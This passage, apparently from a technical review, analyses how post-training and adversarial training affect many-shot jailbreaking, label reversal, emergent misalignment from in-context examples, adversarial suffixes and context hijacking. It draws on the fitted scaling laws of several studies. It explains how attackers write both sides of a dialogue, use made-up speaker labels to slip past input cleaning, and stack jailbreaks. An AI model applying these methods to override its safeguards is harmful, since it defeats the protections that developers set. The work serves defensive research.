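sentences is then enough to bring the model's average behaviour score to within ε of the bad component's worst guaranteed level. With p = e^(−20), or about two in a billion, b = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about five sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds fewer than two more. In the regression account, by contrast, a stronger default multiplies the required length.

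Wolf and colleagues estimated that the change in Llama 2 13B Chat's agreeableness would come after about three sentences, and it came after roughly that many. They could not extract the model's actual components, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad component.

The proof requires a bad component that stays bad after every possible prompt and keeps a fixed positive weight in the mixture. A non-zero probability of the behaviour is not enough. For example, a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests regardless of what came before gives ten compliances in a row a probability of 10^(−20), while a persistently harmful component would make them far more likely. As the run gets longer, the largest weight that component could have falls towards zero, so no positive p works. The theorem therefore does not apply, and no number of demonstrations raises the 1%.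 This case corresponds to a direction without variance in the regression model.

Still, a model trained on human text is unlikely to be like that. A speaker who has been cruel for ten pages is usually cruel on the eleventh, and a good predictor learns this. In the many-shot results, Claude 2.0's compliance depended heavily on what came before. So it is reasonable to assume that a pretrained model has a persistent bad component. The theorem leaves open whether post-training can remove that component or only shrink its weight.

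The assumption that each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence is weaker. Wolf and colleagues estimated b at about 20 per sentence for agreeableness. Claude 2.0 needed about 128 demonstrations to comply with half the requests in the deception category. If each had added 20 to the log-odds, the initial odds would have been around e^(−2,500), which is implausibly small. Each demonstration must have added much less, as in Arora and colleagues' fits, where each counted for only a few percent of the prescribed update.

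Wolf and colleagues note that the evidence per sentence may also decline as a power law, which changes how the required prompt length depends on p. Suppose log(1/p) is 30 and the first demonstration contributes 1. If every later one contributes the same, 30 demonstrations make the odds even. If the nth contributes 1/√n, it takes about 250. If it contributes 1/n, it takes more than a trillion, so the prompt exists in principle but is too long to use in practice.

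In an ordinary conversation, the model's own replies also count as evidence. Each refusal is more probable under the good component, so the user has to offset it with extra text, in proportion to the length of the replies. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids the need for this extra text because the attacker writes both sides of the dialogue.

The theory also suggests that post-training might lower the starting odds of a bad answer while increasing the effect of each demonstration. Wolf and colleagues estimated b to be about five times larger in the Llama 2 chat model, which had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, than in the pretrained one. They offer this as a conjecture, since the estimates come from fine-tuned stand-ins. Anil and colleagues instead found a higher intercept and roughly the same exponent after post-training.

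## Experiments that change training and then add demonstrations

Post-training could make a model harder to override by moving its default further from the unwanted behaviour, strengthening the prior on that default so that each demonstration counts for less, or removing the model's ability to learn the behaviour from examples. In regression theory, each of these changes affects the curve differently. The table applies the formula for an ideal learner whose default initially has the weight of 10 examples, and gives the remaining squared distance between the learner and the demonstrated task.

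| Examples | No change | Default twice as far away | Prior twice as strong | Half the squared distance unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.50 |

A removed ability can be identified with certainty only on long prompts, where the other two changes look almost the same as each other. A longer prompt can overcome those two changes but not a removed ability.

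### Ordinary post-training

Anil and colleagues measured the NLL of insulting answers at several stages of supervised fine-tuning and of reinforcement learning, with up to a few dozen shots. For reinforcement learning they did the same with deceptive answers. As training went on, the curves rose but stayed about as steep. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but it describes harmful behaviour becoming less likely, which in their formula is a higher intercept.)

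Reinforcement learning can also make a model more confident in general, which would raise the NLL of any answer it does not favour. To check this, the researchers rescored insulting answers from Claude 2.0 at softmax temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over possible next tokens. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the curve by only a small fraction of the amount that reinforcement learning had raised it, so overconfidence explains little of the rise.

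### Training on the attack itself

Anil and colleagues then trained models on many-shot prompts. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts with 1 to 10 demonstrations in which the demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the final question could each be harmful or benign. The final answer was benign in all eight combinations. They trained on up to about a billion tokens and tested with up to 30 demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, they took a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks containing up to 10 demonstrations. Increasing the share of attacks to as much as half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference.

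Both kinds of training raised the intercept for harmful answers but left the exponent about the same. The floor K did not change significantly either.

After enough supervised fine-tuning, demonstrations of benign answers no longer made a benign answer more likely. This would happen if fine-tuning had shifted the model's default towards benign answers, because the model would already give the kind of answer demonstrated. A general loss of in-context learning would have the same effect, but it should also have stopped harmful demonstrations from making a harmful answer more likely.

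A stronger prior explains the results less well. In the regression formula, doubling the strength of a prior worth 10 examples flattens the slope at 16 examples from −1.2 to −0.9. Anil and colleagues saw no such flattening.

However, these curves only weakly support the report that K stayed the same, because they score whole answers, whose NLL changes little with n. Suppose the NLL of an answer falls from 120 at one shot to 101 at 32 shots, an exponent of 0.05, and training then raises the one-shot value to 150. If training multiplied C, the value at 32 shots would be 126. If it instead added 30 to the floor, K, the value would be 131. These values differ by less than 4%, even though a longer prompt can make up for a higher C but not a higher K.

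Some of the rise in the intercept may also come from a change in writing style that is unrelated to safety. A helpful-only model wrote the harmful answers, and post-training teaches a model to write differently. This raises the NLL of those answers even if the model is just as willing to comply in its own words.

### How many more shots an attacker needs

With no floor, an attacker who wants to bring the NLL down to a target L needs

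n = (C/L)^(1/α)

shots. Doubling C multiplies this number by 2^(1/α). If there is a floor below the target, L − K replaces L and the multiplier stays the same.

| Exponent | Shots multiplied by, if C rises 10% | Shots multiplied by, if C doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.07 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1,024 |
| 0.08 | 3.3 | about 5,800 |

Anil and colleagues write that a unit increase in the intercept makes the required number of shots grow exponentially. This is right if the intercept means log C, the height of the line on logarithmic axes, because adding 1 to log C multiplies the required number of shots by e^(1/α). The number of shots grows as a power law in C itself.

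A higher intercept can be enough to stop the attack if the context window is finite. The longest prompts for harmful requests had 205 demonstrations in nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens each. A window of a million tokens would hold about 2,900 such demonstrations, 14 times as many. If an attack now works with 205 demonstrations, making it need more than fit in that window would require a developer to multiply C by 14 if the exponent is 1, by 3.7 if it is 0.5, and by only 1.3 if it is 0.1.

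The choice of exponent therefore matters. The NLL of whole paragraphs gives an exponent of at most 0.08 for harmful requests, while the success rates give 0.7 to 1. A developer who used 0.08 would think that a 10% rise in C more than triples the number of shots an attacker needs, when the true increase could be close to 10%. An attacker can also lower C again by adding another jailbreak to the prompt. Anil and colleagues found that one such combination made harmful answers more likely at every length they tested.

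### Suppressing a source in small models

Arora and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the small networks they had trained on sequences from five random sources. Each source was a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The networks had 1 to 16 layers and were trained with about the same total computation. Those with at least three layers could learn in context which source a prompt came from. A shot is a short string from one source, and the score is the probability that the network gives to the correct last symbol of the next string.

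The researchers then fine-tuned each network on strings from a single favoured source, using between 1% and 100% as much data as five passes through the pretraining data. They then gave the network demonstrations from the other four sources to see whether context would bring back the suppressed behaviour.

They fitted their Bayesian law to the resulting curves. The law separates the prior on each source from task knowledge, which is how well the network predicts a source once it has identified that source. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but preserved most of the task knowledge. Past a certain amount of data, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source, and larger networks needed more data to reach that point. Knowledge of the suppressed sources eventually declined too, at about the same amount of data for every network size.

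In this law, a lower prior only delays the curve, which is equivalent to moving its starting point. In regression, a stronger prior makes each demonstration count for less, which would appear in this law as a lower efficiency η. Light fine-tuning thus moved the starting point, and heavy fine-tuning also removed ability.

A lower prior is also a weaker defence under this law than a higher intercept is under a power law. In the earlier example, with likelihoods of 0.99 and 0.01 and an efficiency of 0.05, making the unwanted task 1,000 times less likely at the start means the attacker needs 30 more demonstrations, whether the attack previously took 40 or 400.

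Arora and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another in matched pairs. The preferred strings came from the favoured source and the rejected ones from the others. DPO damaged task knowledge more than fine-tuning did, and it damaged knowledge of the favoured source too, probably because it rewards only the gap between the two probabilities. It also changed the shape of the curves, so a change in intercept or exponent alone would not describe what happened to these networks. The average error of a fitted power law was 0.027 after pretraining, 0.070 after fine-tuning and 0.085 after DPO.

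The effect of network size depends partly on how the networks are trained. When every network received the same number of training steps instead of the same amount of computation, the small ones were undertrained. The small networks' task knowledge then changed much faster during fine-tuning, which made fine-tuning look more superficial in large networks than it was. Comparisons between models of different sizes from the same family could have the same flaw.

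### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues also compared the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They concluded that instruction tuning lowers the prior probability of unsafe behaviour but leaves the model able to learn it from context. Their fitted constants suggest that tuning changed more than the prior. In the table, the ceiling is the probability of the demonstrated answer once the model is certain of the task. The personality tests have two ceilings, one for each direction of the trait.

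| Test | Efficiency, Base | Efficiency, Instruct | Ceiling, Base | Ceiling, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

On the personality tests, efficiency (η) fell by more than half. The speed of learning depends on η log(P₊/P₋), so a lower η does not by itself imply a stronger prior in the regression sense. Suppose a model with one direction of the trait gives the opposite answer with the remaining probability. For psychopathy, each demonstration then adds about 0.08 to the log-odds in Base and about 0.3 in Instruct. By this rough calculation, the Instruct model starts further from the unwanted answer but learns it faster. Wolf and colleagues conjectured the same from their estimates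 for Llama 2. The higher ceilings also show that instruction tuning did not remove the ability to adopt these traits.

The result on HarmBench was different. The fitted ceiling on the probability fell from 0.85 to 0.39, which raises the floor of the NLL from 0.17 to 0.94. A true ceiling of 0.39 would mean that no number of demonstrations could push the probability above 39%, and so that instruction tuning had removed part of the ability. These data cannot establish such a lasting limit, because the fit was poor, with an error of 0.19, and the context was limited to 8,000 tokens. The score is also the probability of one short opening phrase, and the Instruct model may comply with a different opening.

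### A fine-tuned model with a flat curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, by Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, reports the clearest change in the exponent. Panickssery is also an author of the original study. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations, number sequences meant to preserve in-context learning, and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper answer. The attacks used either 8 to 49 shots of harmful answers or 8 to 65 shots of insults.

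Half of the attacks used made-up speaker labels, to prepare the model for attackers who use them when input cleaning removes the standard labels from user input.

The table gives the slopes on logarithmic axes for attacks with up to 48 shots. The margins of error are 0.001 to 0.002.

| Test set | Original model, made-up labels | Fine-tuned, standard labels | Fine-tuned, made-up labels |
|---|---|---|---|
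| Harmful questions 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions 2 | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful questions 3 | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

With standard labels, the original model's slope was the same on insults and steeper on the harmful questions. After fine-tuning, three of the four curves were flat or rose slightly, so harmful demonstrations no longer made a harmful answer more likely in those three cases. On the first set of harmful questions, the fine-tuned model still learned from the demonstrations, but more slowly.

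Two AI judges rated 3% to 4% of the original model's answers as appropriate after 48 insulting demonstrations, compared with 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's. On the first set of harmful questions, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate answers from about 55% to 98%. Input cleaning alone raised the original model's share to 99% or 100% on all three harmful sets, but only to between 27% and 46% on insults.

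Without demonstrations, the two models were about equally well behaved, at 92% or better on every set. For insults, the intercepts on logarithmic axes were also close, at 0.37 for the original model with made-up labels and 0.35 for the fine-tuned model with standard ones. But the effect of demonstrations had disappeared, which is strong evidence that fine-tuning removed the ability, at least within the lengths tested.

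The loss was also selective. Given anywhere from 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original at converting strings of digits into words for odd and even, a task that a model can learn only from the examples. Its scores on a standard conversation benchmark did not differ significantly from the original's, and it refused fewer harmless requests. However, judges who compared the two models' replies in ordinary conversations preferred the original's in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%. A single linear layer could not lose one kind of in-context learning and keep another that depends on the same directions, but a nonlinear network could if it distinguished the demonstrations to ignore from the rest.

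### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Ackerman and Panickssery's results contradict the general claim that fine-tuning cannot change the exponent, but not the finding that training on short attacks fails to protect against longer ones. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 shots and tested on up to 48, so they never tested the model on attacks longer than those it was trained on.

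The amount of training does not explain the difference. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 4,000 examples, each of which had to fit in a window of about 8,000 tokens, for a total of at most 33 million tokens, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to a billion.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the attacks that used made-up labels, and report that without them the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Training on varied formats may have taught the model to ignore harmful demonstrations in general, rather than only those in one layout. The models also differ, and a small Llama model may be easier to change than a Claude model.

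Testing the fine-tuned model, or a similar one with a longer window, at several hundred shots would settle most of this. For the set where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolated that jailbreaks would start again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the window they used, but a small part of a million-token window. On the other three sets, a straight-line extrapolation predicts that the attack never succeeds, but this is risky because a stronger prior would also produce a flat curve on short prompts.

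### Reversing the meaning of labels

Context might also override training other than safety training. Experiments with reversed labels, like the one by Shi and colleagues, don't involve refusal, but test how strongly a model relies on the meanings it learned in pretraining for labels such as "positive" and "negative".

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples, all with reversed labels, and concluded that small models cannot learn the reversal. The main evidence was an "override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

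The share of answers that match the reversed labels is more informative. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly 90.4% of the time on one set of film reviews. After eight examples, 52.6% of its answers matched the reversed labels. The examples changed its answers, but with only two labels, a rate near 50% could mean either that the model had partly adopted the new rule or that it was guessing.

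Regression theory predicts this halfway point. When n examples demonstrate the exact opposite of the default, the ideal estimate is the default multiplied by (λ − n)/(λ + n), which is zero when n equals λ. On this reading, which is not Krishna Kumar's, the usual meaning of the labels is worth about eight examples. By the same rough measure, Claude 2.0's refusal of deceptive requests was worth about 128 examples, since the model complied half the time at that point. The models and tasks differ too much to compare more than orders of magnitude.

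Demonstrations had less effect on other tasks. In one, the model had to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the demonstrations rotated three labels instead of swapping two. Only 24% to 27% of the model's answers matched the demonstrated rule, and more than half were still correct under the original labels. This suggests a stronger prior, but eight examples are too few to rule out a limit that more demonstrations would not overcome.

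Krishna Kumar describes earlier studies with mixed results. Wei and colleagues found that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually reverse labels, while smaller ones could not. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples cannot fully overcome the label relationships learned in pretraining, which would be a case of removed or missing ability.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite for small models. All the models in its label-reversal test learned the reversed rule, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The smaller one is a hybrid, and the larger is a state-space model, which compresses earlier text into a running summary instead of attending to each token. Overriding pretraining therefore does not require softmax attention. This is consistent with the linear-attention theory, because a linear layer can also keep its average of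 y_i x_i as a running sum.

Changing the weights seems to override label meanings more easily than adding examples does. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) asked a model whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. In-context learning alone did very badly. Fine-tuning did much better, especially when the training prompts also contained examples. The pretrained meaning could therefore be overridden, but the examples in a prompt were too weak to do it.

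### Narrow examples with broad effects

A few examples can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues later produced the same effect with examples in the prompt, without changing any weights.

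Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, studied what makes such a prompt work. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions mostly on other subjects. They repeated this with ten separate sets of examples. When the advice appeared as earlier answers by an assistant, 30.6% of replies were misaligned after the money advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. When it appeared as excerpts from documents, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. Leaving out every question related to money, danger, health or crime made little difference.

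Further tests showed that the text affected the model's replies only if the model treated it as behaviour to continue. Questions and answers labelled as bad examples had no effect. When documents came with an instruction to imitate them, 68% of replies were misaligned, but the same instruction with safe advice produced no misaligned replies. In Bayesian terms, a demonstration seems to count as evidence only if the model takes it to show how the assistant behaves. Regression theory doesn't make this distinction, because every pair of x and y counts as an example of the task.

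Eight examples are enough, which suggests that Gemini has a weak prior on some general trait, such as recklessness. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations about discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for deception. The two results seem at odds, but most of the questions to Gemini were innocent, so the demonstrations did not have to overcome a refusal.

The effect varied widely across other models. It was smaller in Grok 4.1, with a gap of 10.9 percentage points for money. Liu and colleagues found no gap in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even at 128 shots, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Post-training may have given these models a stronger prior or removed the ability. The open models' results at 128 shots make it less likely that post-training merely moved the default, but incoherent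 replies are hard to interpret.

In Gemini, the effect for money was largest with two to eight examples, then weakened as refusals became more common. Neither a power law nor a fixed linear-attention layer can produce this reversal. A longer run of reckless answers may be easier for the model to detect and refuse. Liu and colleagues counted misaligned replies but did not measure NLL, so the probability of a reckless answer may have kept rising among non-refusals.

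## Predictions from linear-attention theory tested on language-model defences

A few theorists have derived a prediction about defences from linear attention and tested it on language models. Most of this work concerns adversarial suffixes, strings of optimised and often meaningless tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model to refuse requests that carry such a suffix. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take a lot of computation to generate for training, so developers want to know how long the training suffixes have to be.

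Shaopeng Fu and colleagues propose in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M. Doubling the length of the training suffixes would then quadruple the length of attack that a model can withstand.

### A suffix as corrupted examples

Fu and colleagues represent the suffix as corrupted examples in a regression prompt. A single layer of linear attention receives n examples of a task, and an adversary corrupts the last M by moving each input x a distance of up to ε, leaving the outputs y unchanged. The adversary chooses the moves that maximise the squared error on the final question. Training minimises this worst-case error with M_train corrupted examples, and testing uses M_test.

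The limit on distance represents the limited vocabulary from which an attacker can choose tokens. Without this limit, no defence of this kind would be possible. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* that replacing one example with an unrestricted one can force the layer to give any answer.

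The worst-case error is too hard to minimise directly, so Fu and colleagues have the layer minimise an upper bound on it. If the inputs are isotropic, their solution is a single step size γ, with

1/γ = 1 + (d + 1)/n + ε²dM²/n²,

where M is M_train. With no corrupted examples, this is the familiar n/(n + d + 1). Adversarial training therefore does only one thing to this layer, which is to make its step smaller.

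The square-root rule follows from the last term. Corrupted examples can shift the layer's answer by an amount proportional to γM_test. When the last term is much larger than the others, γ is proportional to 1/M_train², so the shift is proportional to M_test/M_train² and stays the same if M_test quadruples whenever M_train doubles. The theorem assumes that ε is about √d and that the corrupted examples do not greatly outnumber the clean ones.

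The table applies the formula to prompts with 20 dimensions, 100 clean examples and ε = √20. Always predicting zero scores 1.

| Corrupted examples in training | Step size γ | Error on a clean prompt | Squared shift from 40 corrupted examples (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 |

The layer becomes robust by learning less from every example, clean or corrupted. After training with 20 corrupted examples, it is not much better on a clean prompt than a layer that ignores the examples. The theorem does not capture this loss of accuracy. Its bound on the error is at least four times the error of always predicting zero, so it describes how one part of the error depends on length but cannot guarantee a useful predictor.

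The rule also applies only when the prompt contains few enough clean examples. With more, the last term in the formula becomes negligible, γ returns to nearly 1, and the length used in training hardly matters.

Robustness may be hard to achieve without losing accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies deeper linear transformers that are given clean examples and then classify a corrupted question. Adversarial training can make them as robust as any classifier can be, but it can lower their accuracy on clean questions even with unlimited data. Robust prediction also requires more demonstrations.

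### The square-root rule in language models

Fu and colleagues tested the rule on five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They trained each model on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. They counted an attack as successful if any of ten responses to a request was harmful. When the training and test suffixes came from the same method, the success rate correlated above 0.7 with √M_test/M_train in every model. When the methods differed, the correlation was often weak or absent, in some cases because training had already reduced success to almost zero.

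A correlation is weak evidence, since almost any theory would predict that attack success rises with the test length and falls with the training length. The results for a larger model, Vicuna 13B, allow a stricter comparison. The table gives the percentage of 100 requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Training suffix | 5 tokens at test | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
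| None | 92 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| 5 tokens | 11 | 19 | 30 | 53 | 55 | 67 | 70 | 68 |
| 20 tokens | 12 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

These numbers rule out a simple proportional rule. When the test suffix was four times as long as the training suffix, attacks succeeded 30% of the time after training on 5 tokens but only 6% after training on 20. The square-root rule, which fits better, predicts the same success rate for training and testing on 5 tokens as for training on 20 and testing on 80. The observed rates were 11% and 6%. But after training on 20 tokens, success did not rise with test length, so the data would fit equally well if training on 20 tokens were enough to defend against every length tested.

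The length of the training suffixes mattered much less against an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language. The attack's success rate against Vicuna 7B fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, and to 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. Many-shot prompts also consist of ordinary text, so the rule may not cover them.

Experiments by Anwar and colleagues suggest that the rule might partly hold for a different reason than the theory gives. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on regression prompts with a few corrupted examples, which also made the networks more robust to larger numbers of corrupted examples. So protection against longer attacks does not require linear attention. However, corrupted examples that worked on a linear layer mostly failed on the GPT-2-style networks, which suggests that the two use different algorithms.

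### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

Continuous adversarial training avoids the computation needed to generate suffixes. It perturbs a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens in the model, and trains the model to refuse anyway. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) ask why training on vectors that correspond to no actual text should protect against text attacks.

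They add an embedding matrix in front of the linear-attention layer. In training, an adversary moves the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, the adversary corrupts the original inputs instead. The main part of the resulting error bound is proportional to

Σσ_i⁴/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

where the singular values σ_i measure how much the embedding matrix stretches each direction, and σ_min is the smallest. The theory thus predicts that larger perturbations in training give better protection against corrupted inputs. For a fixed embedding matrix the mechanism is the same as before, since a large ε makes the layer respond less to all its examples.

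The bound is also lower when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore trained real models with a penalty on the variance of the singular values. The penalty follows only loosely from the bound. If all the singular values equal σ, their variance is zero, but the bound can still be high or low depending on how σ compares with ε.

The table gives results for six models. Each attack success rate is an average over six attacks, calculated from the paper's results. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older model, adjusted for answer length.

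| Model | Attack success, original | Continuous training | With penalty | Win rate, original | Continuous training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
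| Gemma 2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Continuous training clearly works, but it makes models considerably less useful. The penalty made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful but slightly less robust, and it made Llama 2 and Qwen more robust but slightly less useful. It did not help Gemma, and it made Llama 3.1 less useful without making it more robust.

It is doubtful whether the penalty caused the gains. The runs with the penalty also put only a fifth as much weight on resisting attacks (0.1 instead of 0.5), which could by itself have made the models more useful. Changing the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect. Fu and Wang suspect their optimiser cancels out such changes. These experiments kept ε at 0.05, so they did not test the prediction that larger perturbations protect better.

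### Context hijacking and depth

Neither of these theories includes a trained default, but *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does. In context hijacking, true statements in the prompt lead a model to a false answer. For example, GPT-2 correctly names tennis as a certain player's best sport, but switches to basketball after reading several times that he is bad at basketball.

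In the model, each task is a direction w, and the label of an input x is the sign of w · x. The directions cluster around a default. A linear transformer with L layers trains on contexts of n_train ordinary examples. The test prompt instead contains n copies of one misleading example. This example closely resembles the final question but lies just across the boundary between the two labels, so its correct label is the wrong answer to the question.

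Li and colleagues show that the best such network takes L gradient steps starting from the default, with a step size roughly proportional to 1/(n_train L). The probability of a wrong answer is then at most

c₁ − c₂(1 − x/L)^L,

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and x is roughly proportional to nd/n_train. More misleading examples make errors more likely, while longer training contexts and more layers make them less likely.

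Experiments with small linear transformers agreed with all three predictions. Accuracy fell towards 50% as misleading examples accumulated, but more slowly in deeper networks and in those trained on longer contexts. These networks had dimension d = 20 and trained on 10 to 40 examples, while the theorem assumes at least about d² examples, or 400. Depth also helped small GPT-2-style networks trained on the same task. In pretrained GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers, deeper models needed more repetitions on average before they changed their answer. In the tennis player example, the answer changed after 2 repetitions with 12 layers, 8 with 24 and 11 with 36.

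The theory predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. As L grows, (1 − x/L)^L quickly approaches e^(−x), so extra layers make little difference. A 12-layer network needs 25% more misleading examples than a single layer to bring this term down to 0.6, but a 36-layer network needs only about 1% more than a 12-layer one. The tennis example, by contrast, needed 5.5 times as many. The deeper GPT-2 models are also wider and may have learned the facts better.

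Other evidence suggests that the benefit of size depends on the task. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers of many sizes with adversarial suffixes. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion parameters. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In Anil and colleagues' many-shot tests, larger models were more vulnerable.

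The hijacking theory also depends on an unusual kind of attention, which adds up the examples' contributions without dividing by their number. If it averaged them, n identical examples would have the same effect as one. GPT-2's softmax attention does average, so repetition must affect the model in some other way, perhaps by diluting attention to the rest of the prompt.

### From corrupted examples to demonstrations

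The length results are the best evidence in this group that linear-attention theory can predict something about real models. But an adversarial suffix is a disturbance optimised against a particular model, while a many-shot prompt is a consistent set of examples of another behaviour. In regression terms, these are uncorrupted examples of a task that the developer does not want the model to learn.

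None of these theories predicts the exponent of the many-shot power law. The square-root rule relates the lengths of two attacks but does not describe how the probability of an unwanted answer changes with the number of demonstrations. The hijacking formula includes the number of examples, but in a deep network their effect approaches its limit exponentially, not as a power law.

The square-root rule gives mixed results at best when applied to shots. Anil and colleagues trained models on attacks of up to 10 shots, but this did not protect the models at 30. The rule would suggest protection at 30 shots, although it leaves the constant of proportionality open. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* fine-tuned a Llama model on up to 49 harmful demonstrations. With a constant of 1, the rule predicts protection up to about 2,400 shots, but the extrapolated limit on the model's weakest test set is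 about 256.

The theory of corrupted examples predicts that a smaller γ raises the error floor, (1 − γ)², for every task that the layer learns from clean examples, and leaves the exponent at 1. If language models behaved the same way, training against suffixes would also make them worse at learning harmless tasks from examples, and longer prompts would not make up the loss. Measuring the curves for harmless and harmful demonstrations before and after such training would test this.
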